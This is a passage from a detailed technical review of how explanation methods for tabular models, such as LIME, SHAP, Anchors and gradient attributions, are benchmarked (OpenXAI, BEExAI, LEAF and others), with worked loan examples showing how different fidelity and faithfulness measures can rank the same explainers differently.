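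Naretto and colleagues got the same reversal on a third table, COMPAS, where the task is to assign convicted people to one of three levels of reoffending risk. Across the three black boxes, LIME's fidelity ran from 0.95 to 0.98 and SHAP's from 0.43 to 0.83, while LIME's faithfulness ran from 0.12 to 0.22 and SHAP's from 0.41 to 0.57. I would not rely heavily on the fidelity figures. For LORE on Adult with CatBoost, the paper reports a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.43, but a score between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation much above 0.14. The paper's overall conclusion that rule explainers do best is also doubtful, because Anchors averaged a fidelity of only 0.22 on COMPAS with CatBoost, and the stability ranking seems to treat higher numbers as better although they mean that explanations change more.

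Later work has not always found a large, consistent advantage for SHAP over LIME in faithfulness. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) compares LIME and SHAP on a neural network for tables, trained from ten random seeds. LIME and SHAP both scored 0.79 in the first test, 0.66 and 0.62 in the second, and 0.79 and 0.86 in the third, with a margin of 0.04 to 0.08 on each score. A random attribution scored between 0.56 and 0.65, so the scale can't be the plain correlation above, on which random numbers would average about zero.

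### SHAP has no surrogate to test

Unlike LIME and LORE, SHAP does not train a surrogate to compare with the black box. Bodria and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the sum of the SHAP values and tested that instead, as they explain in a one-sentence footnote.

Taken literally, this should have given SHAP a perfect score. For each applicant in the loan example, the Shapley values add up to the score minus the baseline's 0.10, so a classifier that approves whenever the sum reaches 0.50 matches the bank's decision on all eight. Logistic regression should be just as easy to copy, yet SHAP's 0.613 for logistic regression on Adult is the lowest fidelity in the table. Either the classifier was poor or "sum" meant something else, so the figure is not evidence that SHAP's values misdescribe the model. The version of SHAP is also uncertain. Bodria and colleagues name a linear version for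 logistic regression and a tree version for XGBoost, while Naretto and colleagues, who print the same scores to two decimals, name Kernel SHAP.

Another way to build a surrogate from SHAP is to apply one applicant's values to everybody. In the loan example this gives 0.10 + 0.50·income + 0.10·savings + 0.05·tenure. This surrogate agrees with the bank on six of the eight applicants but wrongly approves the one with income alone (0.60) and the one with income and tenure (0.65). SHAP's fidelity is therefore 0.75, compared with 1 under the other construction and 0.875 for LIME.

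SHAP's three coefficients are the same as LIME's, and only the constant differs. LIME lowers it to 0.05, which spreads the error evenly over all eight applicants, while SHAP keeps it at 0.10, which matches the model exactly for the baseline and the explained applicant. An applicant would see identical numbers for income, savings and tenure in both explanations, yet a benchmark would score one explainer as clearly more faithful to the model.

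*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result on 16 tables. LIME sometimes had lower error than the paper's two proposed explainers, and the paper attributes this to LIME's explanations not being anchored to the case being explained. The proposed explainers did better than LIME on the paper's own measure of relevance, and larger samples did not make up for LIME's lack of anchoring.

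### The choice of neighbourhood

Surrogate fidelity also depends on which cases count as near. In the loan example, if the tester keeps only the explained applicant and the three applicants who differ from her in one feature, both surrogates make one mistake in four, on the applicant with income and tenure. LIME's lead of 0.875 to 0.75 becomes a tie at 0.75, though neither explanation has changed.

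Bodria and colleagues test each surrogate on the cases used to train it, so LIME is tested on randomly perturbed copies and LORE on copies generated by a genetic algorithm. The fidelity columns therefore compare explainers tested on different cases.

*To trust or not to trust an explanation* (2021) introduces LEAF, a program that scores linear explanations of single predictions. LEAF draws a common neighbourhood of points around the case, as LIME does, and measures agreement there with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. According to the paper, the result depends heavily on how LEAF draws these points and may be biased toward LIME, which fits its surrogate to points drawn the same way. LEAF therefore adds three other measures.

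Local concordance compares the model f with the explanation g only at the case x being explained. It equals max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|), where g uses just the K features shown to the reader. If the loan explanation shows income and savings but omits tenure, SHAP's total is 0.70 instead of 0.75, and its concordance is 0.95. SHAP therefore guarantees an exact match at the case only when the explanation includes all the features.

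Reiteration similarity is the average overlap between the sets of features that an explainer selects when it explains the same case repeatedly. For two sets, the overlap is the number of features in both divided by the number in at least one.

Prescriptivity tests whether the explanation works as advice. The program finds the nearest point x′ at which the surrogate predicts a change of decision, then asks the black box about that point. With the boundary at 0.5, the measure is max(0, 1 − 2·|f(x′) − 0.5|). One example is a 49-year-old smoker with a predicted heart risk of 0.81. Following SHAP's explanation, LEAF changed three of her features, including her systolic blood pressure, which went from 235 to 125.5. The model then gave 0.49, for a prescriptivity of about 0.98. (A doctor would want to know whether she could make those changes, which the measure ignores.)

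The paper's first demonstration compares LIME and SHAP on one person's prediction. A random forest uses ten features to predict whether someone often consumes caffeine, and it gives this person 0.72. With four features shown, LIME had higher local fidelity than SHAP (0.762 to 0.375), but SHAP had higher concordance (0.949 to 0.78). SHAP also selected the same features in all 50 runs and gave better advice about how to change the prediction. Low local fidelity may mean that the surrogate is bad, or only that the neighbourhood contains a curved boundary that no straight line could follow.

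SHAP was less stable on wider tables. The implementation calculates exact values only for up to about 11 features and uses sampling beyond that. On tables with 15, 30 and 279 features, SHAP's selections also varied between runs, and the paper concludes that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME.

The LEAF paper also suggests why SHAP tends to score best on faithfulness. LIME rates a feature as important if varying it around the case changes the output a lot, whereas SHAP measures the effect of moving it from a background value to the case's own value. A removal test does the reverse, replacing the case's value with the background value. Suppose the score climbs steeply with age and an applicant's age equals the background value. Replacing it changes nothing, so SHAP's attribution of zero agrees with the test. A slope fitted to nearby ages would be large and would count against LIME,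 even though it correctly describes how the score would change with age.

### Separate scores for rules and attributions

A rule is even harder to summarize in a single fidelity score, because it makes no prediction for cases outside its conditions. "If income, savings and tenure, then approve" is always right where it applies. If a tester takes it to mean that everyone else is refused, it is wrong about the applicant with only income and savings, and scores 7/8. Bodria and colleagues don't explain how they handled cases outside a rule. Their notes on running time mention a minimum precision of 0.40, far below the 0.95 in the original Anchors paper. If the fidelity test also used 0.40, Anchors' score of 0.620 on German Credit is unsurprising.

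Two explainers with high fidelity can give the same person different rules. For a 35-year-old man whom XGBoost predicted to earn over $50,000, the Anchors rule used education, occupation, weekly hours, relationship and age. LORE's rule used education, race, type of employer, capital gains and capital losses. The rules share only education, although both explainers have an average fidelity of about 0.98 on that model. LORE's rule includes the condition "Race > 0.86", which makes sense only to someone who knows how the program turned race into a number. It also requires capital losses of at most 1,306, while the counterfactual printed below it reverses the prediction at 436 or more, so a similar man with losses of 1,000 would fit both the rule and the counterfactual, even though they give opposite predictions.

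Standard software could at least make such choices visible. Afful's *ExplainBench* (2025) offers a common interface for benchmarking LIME, SHAP and DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, on Adult, COMPAS and Lending Club loan data. Afful promises case studies and a quantitative evaluation in the introduction, but the paper goes from describing the software to discussing its strengths without reporting any scores. It therefore adds no evidence about which explainer is better.

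Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, do report scores on four medical tables. They measure fidelity for LIME and SHAP, and precision and coverage for Anchors, rather than putting rules and attributions on one scale. All three methods explain the same kind of model, a random forest of 100 trees, so differences between black boxes aren't confused with differences between explainers.

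Bodria and colleagues measure fidelity in two ways, both only at the explained case, not at nearby cases. Score fidelity is 1 minus the absolute difference between the model's probability and the explainer's. Decision fidelity is the share of cases in which the model and the explainer give the same class. The Anchors figures below are for a precision threshold of 0.95.

| Table | LIME: score fidelity | LIME: decision fidelity | SHAP: score fidelity | Anchors: precision | Anchors: coverage | Anchors: conditions per rule |
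|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 0.890 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 2.81 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.832 | 0.538 | 1.000 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 13.89 |
| Breast cancer | 0.883 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 2.05 |
| Early diabetes | 0.791 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 3.22 |

SHAP scores 1.000 by construction, because the values from its tree version add up exactly to a random forest's output. Qureshi and colleagues caution against reading the score as evidence that SHAP is better than LIME. Bodria and colleagues reported a lower score for SHAP, 0.877 on Adult with XGBoost, also a tree ensemble, because they tested a classifier they built themselves.

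LIME reproduced the forest's probabilities least accurately on the early-diabetes table, but it reproduced the forest's decisions least accurately on the retinopathy table, where the two agreed on 53.8% of cases, little better than chance. The forest itself was right on only 68% of the retinopathy cases, so many of its predictions were probably close to the cut-off, where a small error in the surrogate can flip the decision.

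Anchors also had difficulty with the retinopathy data. Its rules had a precision of 0.94, but they averaged almost 14 conditions, on a table with 19 columns, and covered about 1% of the patients. Accepting a precision of 0.90 shortened the rules to 11 conditions and raised coverage to 2%.

Qureshi and colleagues also checked whether LIME and SHAP ranked the most important features in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.66 on early diabetes and 0.46 on Caesarean sections, but only 0.16 on breast cancer and 0.08 on retinopathy. On the last two datasets, a doctor who switched explainers would often see the important features ranked differently for the same prediction.

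## OpenXAI: checking explanations against models whose reasoning is known

In Bodria and colleagues' tests, LIME scored higher on surrogate fidelity and SHAP scored higher on faithfulness. The tests could not settle which explainer described the black boxes better, because nobody knew how the black boxes weighted their features. A tester can avoid this problem by using a model whose reasoning is already known, such as a logistic regression, where the coefficients show which feature counts most and in which direction. If an explainer gets this model wrong, there is little reason to trust it on a neural network.

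*OpenXAI* turned this idea into a public benchmark in 2022. It has one synthetic table and seven real ones: German Credit, Adult, COMPAS, HELOC (9,871 applications for credit secured on a home), Give Me Some Credit (102,209 borrowers), a diabetes table with 768 patients and the Framingham heart study with 4,240. Each table has between 7 and 23 features and comes with two trained models, a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers. The benchmark has no tree ensembles, a serious gap for tabular data, but four of its six explainers need gradients and could not have run on them.

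Those four methods all start from the slope of the model's output along each feature. Vanilla Gradients reports the slope at the case being explained. SmoothGrad averages the slope over slightly noisy copies of the case, and Integrated Gradients averages it along a straight line from a baseline to the case. Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. The other two explainers are LIME and SHAP. The benchmark also scores random numbers as if they were an explanation, which is one of the most useful parts of its design.

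### Scoring an explanation against the coefficients

Suppose a second bank uses a logistic regression with three features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

log-odds of repaying = −1 + 3·income − 2·debt + 1·tenure

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Income has the coefficient with the largest magnitude, followed by debt and then tenure. For one applicant, an explainer assigns 0 to income, −1.0 to debt and −0.4 to tenure.

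Write T_k(e) for the k features with the largest numbers in the explanation e, ignoring signs, and T_k(g) for the k features with the largest coefficients. Let S be the features that are in both sets. Then

feature agreement = |S| / k

rank agreement = (number of features in S with the same rank in both lists) / k

sign agreement = (number of features in S with the same sign in both lists) / k

A stricter version, signed rank agreement, counts only features that match in both rank and sign. Pairwise rank agreement needs no k. With d features in all, it is

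pairwise rank agreement = (number of pairs that both lists put in the same order) / [d(d − 1)/2]

The sixth measure is Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists.

| k | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The explanation ranks debt first instead of income, and it gives tenure a negative sign although the coefficient is positive. Of the three feature pairs, only debt and tenure are in the right order, so pairwise rank agreement is 1/3.

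Feature agreement always reaches 1 when k covers every feature, so an average score depends on which values of k it includes. According to *OpenXAI*, the reported figures average over all values of k. Random numbers would then score about 0.52 on HELOC's 23 features, but their reported score is 0.149, which fits an average over k from 1 to 6, roughly the top quarter of the features.

### Measuring the prediction gap

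A neural network has no coefficients to look up, so the benchmark also has two measures that work without a known answer. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average change in the predicted probability when a program adds a little noise to the top k features and leaves the rest alone:

PGI = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ], where x′ is x with noise added to the features in T_k(e)

The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same average, but with the noise added to all the other features. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU.

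The program makes 100 noisy copies of each case, using normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on features that mostly range from 0 to 1. Yes-or-no columns can't change by a small amount, so the program flips them about 8% of the time, which gives the same average change as the noise in a numerical column. Adding small noise doesn't require choosing a baseline value, and it produces fewer impossible people than removing features does.

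It also means that PGI measures slopes. At the second bank, noise of this size changes the log-odds by about 0.24 on average when added to income, 0.16 when added to debt and 0.08 when added to tenure. These figures are the coefficients times 0.08, so they don't depend on the applicant's own income, debt or tenure. An explanation that ranks debt first therefore scores lower on PGI than one that ranks income first, just as it did when compared with the coefficients.

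### LIME scores well and SHAP scores close to random

The 2024 revision of *OpenXAI* scores up to 1,000 test cases per table. The scores below show how closely the explanations agreed with the coefficients of logistic regression on two of the tables.

| Explainer | HELOC: feature | HELOC: rank | HELOC: pairwise | Adult: feature | Adult: rank | Adult: pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
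| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.923 | 0.924 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.205 | 0.029 | 0.599 | 0.359 | 0.138 | 0.538 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.603 | 0.363 | 0.041 | 0.627 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.073 | 0.501 |

SHAP's pairwise score on HELOC is 0.603, not far above the 0.500 that random numbers get. Its rank agreement is below random on both datasets, and its feature agreement is also below random on Give Me Some Credit (0.140 against 0.197).

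On the neural networks, the PGI scores were:

| Table | Random | SHAP | LIME | Vanilla Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.053 | 0.092 | 0.117 | 0.116 |
| German Credit | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| HELOC | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Adult | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| COMPAS | 0.035 | 0.072 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.026 | 0.053 | 0.101 | 0.102 |
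| Diabetes | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Framingham | 0.047 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.089 |

LIME beats SHAP on seven of the eight tables. For logistic regression on Adult, PGI is 0.126 for LIME and 0.062 for SHAP, whereas Bodria and colleagues' removal test put SHAP well ahead with the same kind of model on the same data.

The benchmark also compares scores between groups of people. On the Adult dataset, the gap in PGU between men and women was most noticeable for SHAP and Gradient × Input, so a bank using either method could in principle give one sex less faithful explanations than the other.

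### The leaderboards and the 2024 revision

In 2022, *OpenXAI* listed "the first ever public XAI leaderboards" (XAI means explainable AI) as one of its three main components. Anyone could submit an explainer, a dataset or a measure through an online form. The 2024 revision no longer lists the leaderboards as a main component, though it still invites entries. Its results cover the same six explainers as in 2022. The number of measures fell from 22 to 11 only because the earlier total separately counted a comparison between groups for each measure.

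Some rankings changed completely between the two versions. The benchmark measures sensitivity, which it calls stability, as the largest ratio of relative change in the explanation to relative change in the input, on a log scale where lower is better. On HELOC with logistic regression, SmoothGrad scored −3.7 in the first release, the best of the six methods. In the revision it scored 10.0, the worst, and Integrated Gradients came first with 1.25.

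The likely cause is the size of the noise. The first release used a default standard deviation of 0.05, while the revision used 0.00001 for this test. SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP rely on random samples, so their output can vary a little even when the input stays the same. Dividing that variation by a change of 0.00001 gives a very large number. In the revision, all three score roughly 10 to 15 on logistic regression, in the same range as random numbers, and these scores probably reflect sampling error more than any real response to the input. Leaderboard positions from before and after the revision can't be compared.

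### A coefficient is not a contribution

The explanation that scored so badly at the second bank was correct. It consists of exact Shapley values on the log-odds scale. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = w_i · (x_i − average of x_i)

where w_i is the coefficient. The applicant has an income of 0.5, a debt of 0.9 and a tenure of 0.2, and the averages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Her income is average, so it contributes nothing to the difference between her and the average applicant. Her high debt lowers her log-odds by 1.0. Her short tenure lowers them by another 0.4, although tenure has a positive coefficient, because she has less of it than most people. A refused applicant who asks why she did worse than others should hear about her debt. If she asks which feature the score responds to most, the answer is income.

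Both answers are true, but only the second counts as correct in the benchmark. This explains most of the ranking in the first table. For a logistic regression, the slope of the output along each feature is that feature's coefficient times a number shared by all features. The three explainers that report slopes or averages of slopes therefore score 1.000 almost by definition. LIME comes close because *OpenXAI* switches off LIME's usual binning and draws copies of the case from a narrow normal distribution around it, so LIME also estimates slopes. On the neural networks, LIME's PGI is within 0.001 of that of Vanilla Gradients on every table.

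SHAP and Gradient × Input take the feature's value into account, and they rank close together near the bottom. By default, the SHAP software replaces removed features with zero. For a linear score, the Shapley value is then the coefficient times the feature's value, which is also what Gradient × Input computes.

Integrated Gradients usually multiplies the average slope by the distance between the case and the baseline, but the benchmark turns this multiplication off. With it on and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients would give the same ranking as Gradient × Input on these models, and its feature agreement on HELOC would drop from 1.000 to about 0.2.

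The definitions also differ when columns are correlated. If a model uses only income, but savings always rise in step with it, the coefficient of savings is zero. Shapley values based on the conditional distribution, which Covert and colleagues favour, split the credit equally between the two columns, because knowing a person's savings is enough to predict the score. Measured against the coefficients, the half that goes to savings is an error, because the model ignores that column.

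### Decision trees and naive Bayes as answer keys

Like logistic regression, decision trees and naive Bayes models are transparent. In a decision tree, the features that matter for a case are those on its path from the root to a leaf. A naive Bayes model treats the features as independent within each class, so a tester can work out how strongly each value favours one class over the other.

In 2023, researchers used all of these, along with linear regression, to test LIME, SHAP and two less common explainers on 14 tables. They trained 35 models and explained each case five times to even out random variation. They measured precision (the share of the features the explainer highlighted that the model relied on), recall (the share of the features the model relied on that the explainer highlighted) and the correlation between the explainer's and the model's rankings of the features.

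LIME and SHAP mostly had high precision and lower recall, so the features they highlighted were usually relevant, but they missed other relevant ones. No explainer ranked the full set of features well, and none was best overall.

LIME did best on linear regression, the same type of model it uses as a surrogate. Its precision on those models fell below 0.5 for only two tables, both with only continuous columns, and was perfect for three tables whose columns were all or mostly categorical. It did poorly on naive Bayes, especially with continuous columns, where the relationship between a feature and the prediction is curved and a straight line fits badly.

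SHAP was extremely precise on decision trees. It did poorly on linear and logistic regression because, as in OpenXAI, its explanations were scored against the coefficients, while the version of SHAP for linear models returns the values given by the formula above. The researchers acknowledged the mismatch and suggested that SHAP suits people making decisions about a case better than engineers checking a model.

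### Synthetic tables and the model that learned something else

To try harder models, a tester can generate synthetic data. XAI-Bench (2021) draws features from a multivariate normal distribution and computes the outcome from a formula. The tester can then change one property at a time. Barr and colleagues, for example, varied the correlation between features and found that the SHAP values shrank.

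The drawback is that the formula describes the data, while the explainer describes a model trained on the data. *OpenXAI* illustrates this with four features, where the outcome depends only on A and B, but C is correlated with A and D with B. A model could rely on C and D and still be very accurate. An explainer that correctly reported this would be marked wrong, because the formula uses only A and B.

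OpenXAI's own generator is meant to prevent this. It draws cases in well-separated clusters, keeps the features independent within each cluster, and gives every cluster its own relevant features and weights. A short proof shows that the most accurate possible model on such a table must use the intended features. But the neural network supplied with the benchmark is right on only 90% of the synthetic cases and the logistic regression on 82%, so the guarantee does not cover them. The logistic regression also has only one set of coefficients, which could not match the different weights of ten clusters. A feature that isn't on a cluster's list can also matter, because its value may show which cluster a case belongs to. The published agreement scores compare explanations with the logistic regression's coefficients, not with the generator's features and weights, even on the synthetic table.

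The most recent figures on synthetic tables come from *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, published in June 2026. It tests the explainers on a separate neural network trained on each of three XAI-Bench tables, which use a linear, a smooth non-linear and a step-shaped formula.

| Formula | Measure | Random | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Faithfulness | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
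| Linear | Correlation with Shapley values | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Linear | Slope error (lower is better) | 5.98 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Non-linear | Faithfulness | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Non-linear | Correlation with Shapley values | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Non-linear | Slope error (lower is better) | 6.00 | 0.43 | 1.61 |
| Steps | Faithfulness | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Steps | Correlation with Shapley values | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
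| Steps | Slope error (lower is better) | 8.81 | 3.20 | 4.38 |

Slope error, a rescaled form of a measure called infidelity, is the average squared difference between the explanation's numbers and the model's actual slopes.

The faithfulness scores are weaker than they look when compared with the random column. If 1 is the maximum, LIME's score is halfway from random to perfect on the linear table and less than a quarter of the way on the non-linear one. On the non-linear table, the margins of error for LIME (0.07), SHAP (0.08) and random (0.06) overlap, so the test can't clearly distinguish either explainer from noise. The problem is clearer in the correlation with Shapley values, where random numbers score close to zero (0.07) and the two explainers score 0.13 and 0.09. Another measure involves retraining the model as features are removed and checking whether the effects come in the expected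 order. Random numbers beat LIME on this measure on all three tables.

Oddly, LIME matches the Shapley values better than SHAP does, especially on the steps table. This could be because Kernel SHAP assumes that features are independent, or because the network learned something other than the formula. SHAP scores better than LIME on faithfulness on that table, so the ranking again depends on the measure.

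### What defenders of the approach can reply

Defenders can accept that a coefficient is not a contribution and still argue that the test is useful. Many people read a SHAP chart as a list of the features that most influence the model's output. They need to know if that list barely agrees with the coefficients of a model as simple as logistic regression. The coefficients also describe the model itself rather than the data, a requirement the earlier synthetic tables failed to meet. *OpenXAI* presents its findings as illustrations of how a benchmark can expose an explainer's limits, which is a more modest claim than naming a winner.

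This is a fair defence of running the test, but it doesn't justify a single ranking of explainers that measure different things. For a linear model, a benchmark could easily fix this by keeping two answer keys, one with the coefficients for explainers that report slopes, and one with the coefficients times each feature's distance from its average for SHAP. Both kinds of explainer would then score perfectly on the second bank's applicant. A SHAP score below 1 on its own key would point to a real error, such as too few samples or a badly chosen baseline.

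Some models that output their own coefficients can't be used to check explanations, because those coefficients can misrepresent how the features affect the outcome. A mesomorphic network is a neural network that produces a new linear formula for each case and predicts with it. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* gives the example of an outcome equal to x₁ + 3x₂. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4 the outcome is 14, but a network could reach it with coefficients of 7 and 0, which suggest that x₂ is irrelevant. In an experiment with a slightly more complicated formula, the true slopes for one case were 0.67 and 0.90. An ordinary mesomorphic network predicted almost as accurately as the noise in the data allowed, yet its coefficients for that case were −0.005 and 0.009. A penalty that forced each formula to hold for nearby cases as well brought the coefficients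 to 0.66 and 0.91.

Success on an easy model doesn't carry over to harder ones, which is a more serious problem for the defence. In the 2026 results, LIME's slope error was 0.00 on the linear table and 3.20 on the steps, and its correlation with the Shapley values fell from 0.89 to 0.13 when the formula became non-linear. An explainer that fails on logistic regression, judged by its own definition, can be ruled out, but one that passes still has to be tested on the tree ensemble or neural network the bank actually uses, which has no coefficients to check it against.

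## BEExAI: removing features on about fifty datasets

For models without such coefficients, a tester can alter the input and record how the prediction changes. Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, did this on 53 tables. They took 45 from a suite published by Inria, a French research institute, and 8 from OpenML-CC18, a curated collection of classification tasks. The Inria tables have between 2,043 and 752,128 rows and are for either binary classification or regression, where the model predicts a number such as a price. The OpenML tables all have more than two classes.

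On each table, BEExAI trains a neural network with three layers of 128 neurons and an XGBoost model with default settings. It runs six explainers on the networks: LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Saliency (another name for Vanilla Gradients), Shapley value sampling and DeepLift. Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders. DeepLift compares each neuron's activity with its activity at a reference input and traces the differences back to the features. On XGBoost, the benchmark runs only LIME and the two Shapley methods, which need no gradients. It explains 1,000 rows from each test set and averages the scores over five random seeds, training a new model for each seed.

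### Six measures of faithfulness

Let T be the features that an explanation ranks highest, by default the top 30%. Write x∖T for the case with those features at their baseline values, and x_T for the case with only those features kept and all the others at baseline. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖T)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x_T)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing its top features lowers the model's score, and low sufficiency, because those features alone nearly reproduce the score. Both measures come from work on text, where the features are words rather than columns.

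In the loan example, the applicant scores 0.75 and every explainer ranks income first. Removing income lowers the score to 0.15, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. Keeping only income gives a score of 0.50, so sufficiency is 0.25. Both measures depend only on the order of the features. The Shapley values (0.50, 0.10 and 0.05) and the one-at-a-time figures (0.60, 0.20 and 0.05) therefore get the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency, although they assign different importance to income and savings.

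AUC-TP also depends only on the order of the features. The program removes features in steps of 10%, most important first, and plots the model's performance at each step from 0% to 100% removed. The score is the area under that curve, and lower is better.

Monotonicity is the share of steps at which the next feature added changes the score at least as much as the one before. The formula in the paper adds the most important feature first, which would give a perfect ranking a score of zero, so the program presumably starts with the least important. In the loan example, adding tenure, then savings, then income changes the score by 0.05, 0 and 0.60, so monotonicity is 1/2. If an explanation ranked savings as least important instead of tenure, the changes would be 0, 0.05 and 0.60, and monotonicity would be a perfect 1, even though removing savings from this applicant lowers the score four times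 as much as removing tenure.

The other two measures use the attributions themselves. Faithfulness correlation, which *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) introduced, extends the single-feature correlation used by Bodria and colleagues to groups:

faithfulness correlation = corr over random groups S of ( Σ_{i in S} φ_i , f(x) − f(x∖S) )

Here φ_i is the attribution of feature i. Sithakoul and colleagues draw 20 groups per case, each with 20% of the features. The group size can change which method scores highest. For the loan applicant, the one-at-a-time figures score slightly higher than the Shapley values when the tester removes single features. When the tester removes two at a time, the Shapley values score 0.98 and the one-at-a-time figures, which double-count the joint effect of income and savings, score 0.93.

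Infidelity comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Instead of removing features, the tester subtracts a random perturbation I from the case:

infidelity = E[ ( Σ_i I_i·φ_i − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

The first term is the change that the attributions predict and the second is the change that the model makes. Lower is better.

### Shapley sampling and Saliency each lead on some measures

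The paper reports full scores for one dataset, Diamonds, where the task is to predict a diamond's price from nine features. These are the scores for the neural network, with prices rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Measure | LIME | Shapley sampling | Kernel SHAP | DeepLift | Integrated Gradients | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.728 | 0.884 | 0.773 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.302 |
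| Comprehensiveness (higher) | 0.101 | 0.110 | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.077 |
| Sufficiency (lower) | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.068 | 0.110 |
| AUC-TP (lower) | 0.232 | 0.204 | 0.223 | 0.243 | 0.200 | 0.238 |
| Monotonicity (higher) | 0.700 | 0.825 | 0.775 | 0.975 | 0.825 | 0.875 |
| Infidelity (lower) | 0.101 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.098 |

Across all the datasets, Shapley sampling came first in over 59% of neural-network cases on each of the first four measures, and no other explainer passed 12%. Monotonicity was almost evenly split between Shapley sampling (33%), DeepLift (32%) and LIME (28%). On infidelity, Saliency came first in 45% of cases. (LIME gave the simplest explanations.)

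Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity, yet they score 0.773 and 0.884 on faithfulness correlation. Nine features have only 512 subsets, so a program could calculate the Shapley values exactly. If both methods use the same baseline, the gap of 0.11 is probably due to sampling error in Kernel SHAP. A user who saw only the ranking might wrongly attribute the lower score to how Kernel SHAP is defined.

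The monotonicity scores rest on less data than 1,000 rows would provide. Nine features allow eight comparisons, and all the scores are multiples of 1/40, as if the program had averaged the rows first and then made eight comparisons for each of the five seeds. If so, DeepLift's lead over Shapley sampling would be 39 correct comparisons to 33, out of 40.

### How two measures of one property can disagree

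The metrics conflict most on Saliency, which scores best on infidelity and by far the worst on faithfulness correlation. Saliency scores are slopes, and Sithakoul and colleagues compute infidelity with random noise. Multiplying a slope by a small change in a feature predicts the change in the output, but multiplying a Shapley value by it does not, because a Shapley value is a contribution rather than a slope.

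At the second bank, the log-odds of repaying are −1 + 3·income − 2·debt + 1·tenure, so the slopes are 3, −2 and 1. For an applicant with an income of 0.1, a debt of 0.1 and a tenure of 0.9, the contributions are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.9, measured from a baseline of zero.

| Explanation | Correlation when one feature goes to zero | Infidelity under noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 1.00 | 0.105 |
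| Slopes | 0.55 | 0 |
| All zeros | undefined | 0.140 |

Both explanations are exactly right about the model. Yet the contributions do only a little better on infidelity than an explanation consisting of zeros.

Yeh and colleagues had already shown which explanation gets the lowest infidelity for several kinds of perturbation. For a vanishingly small change to one feature, it is the gradient. If the tester sets one feature at a time to zero, the best attributions, multiplied by the feature values, equal the resulting changes in the model's output. If the tester sets random groups of features to zero with Kernel SHAP's weighting, these products equal the Shapley values. So an infidelity score means little unless we know which perturbation was used. Yeh and colleagues also recommend comparing slopes and contributions separately, which BEExAI does not do.

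Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a similar result for tests that remove features in order of importance. On a linear model, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion (removing one feature at a time) are optimal when the test sets features to zero, while Saliency and SmoothGrad are optimal when it adds uniform noise instead. This split is close to the one in the 2024 results, and it can occur without correlated columns or a complicated model.

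The small-perturbation theorem can't fully explain Saliency's lead, because the benchmark adds large noise. The noise's standard deviation is the average distance between points in the dataset. For nine columns of similar spread, that is roughly four times the standard deviation of a single column, enough to push most diamonds far outside the range of the data. The best explanation is then an average of slopes over a wide region, which Saliency's single slope may match poorly. On Diamonds, the six infidelity scores run only from 0.098 to 0.107, with standard deviations of 0.003 or 0.004, so Saliency barely leads on infidelity there, while it loses by a wide margin on faithfulness correlation.

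Measures can also disagree when both remove features and use the same baseline. In the loan example, suppose one explanation names savings as the most important feature and another names tenure. Removing savings lowers the score by 0.20 and removing tenure lowers it by 0.05, so the first explanation has better comprehensiveness. Savings affect the score only when the applicant has an income, which the sufficiency test removes, so keeping savings alone leaves the score 0.65 below the original. Keeping tenure alone leaves it 0.60 below, so the second explanation has better sufficiency.

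In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) built a small model with four yes-or-no features, and three measures each gave a different winner on it.

| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower) | Comprehensiveness (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 19 | 14 |
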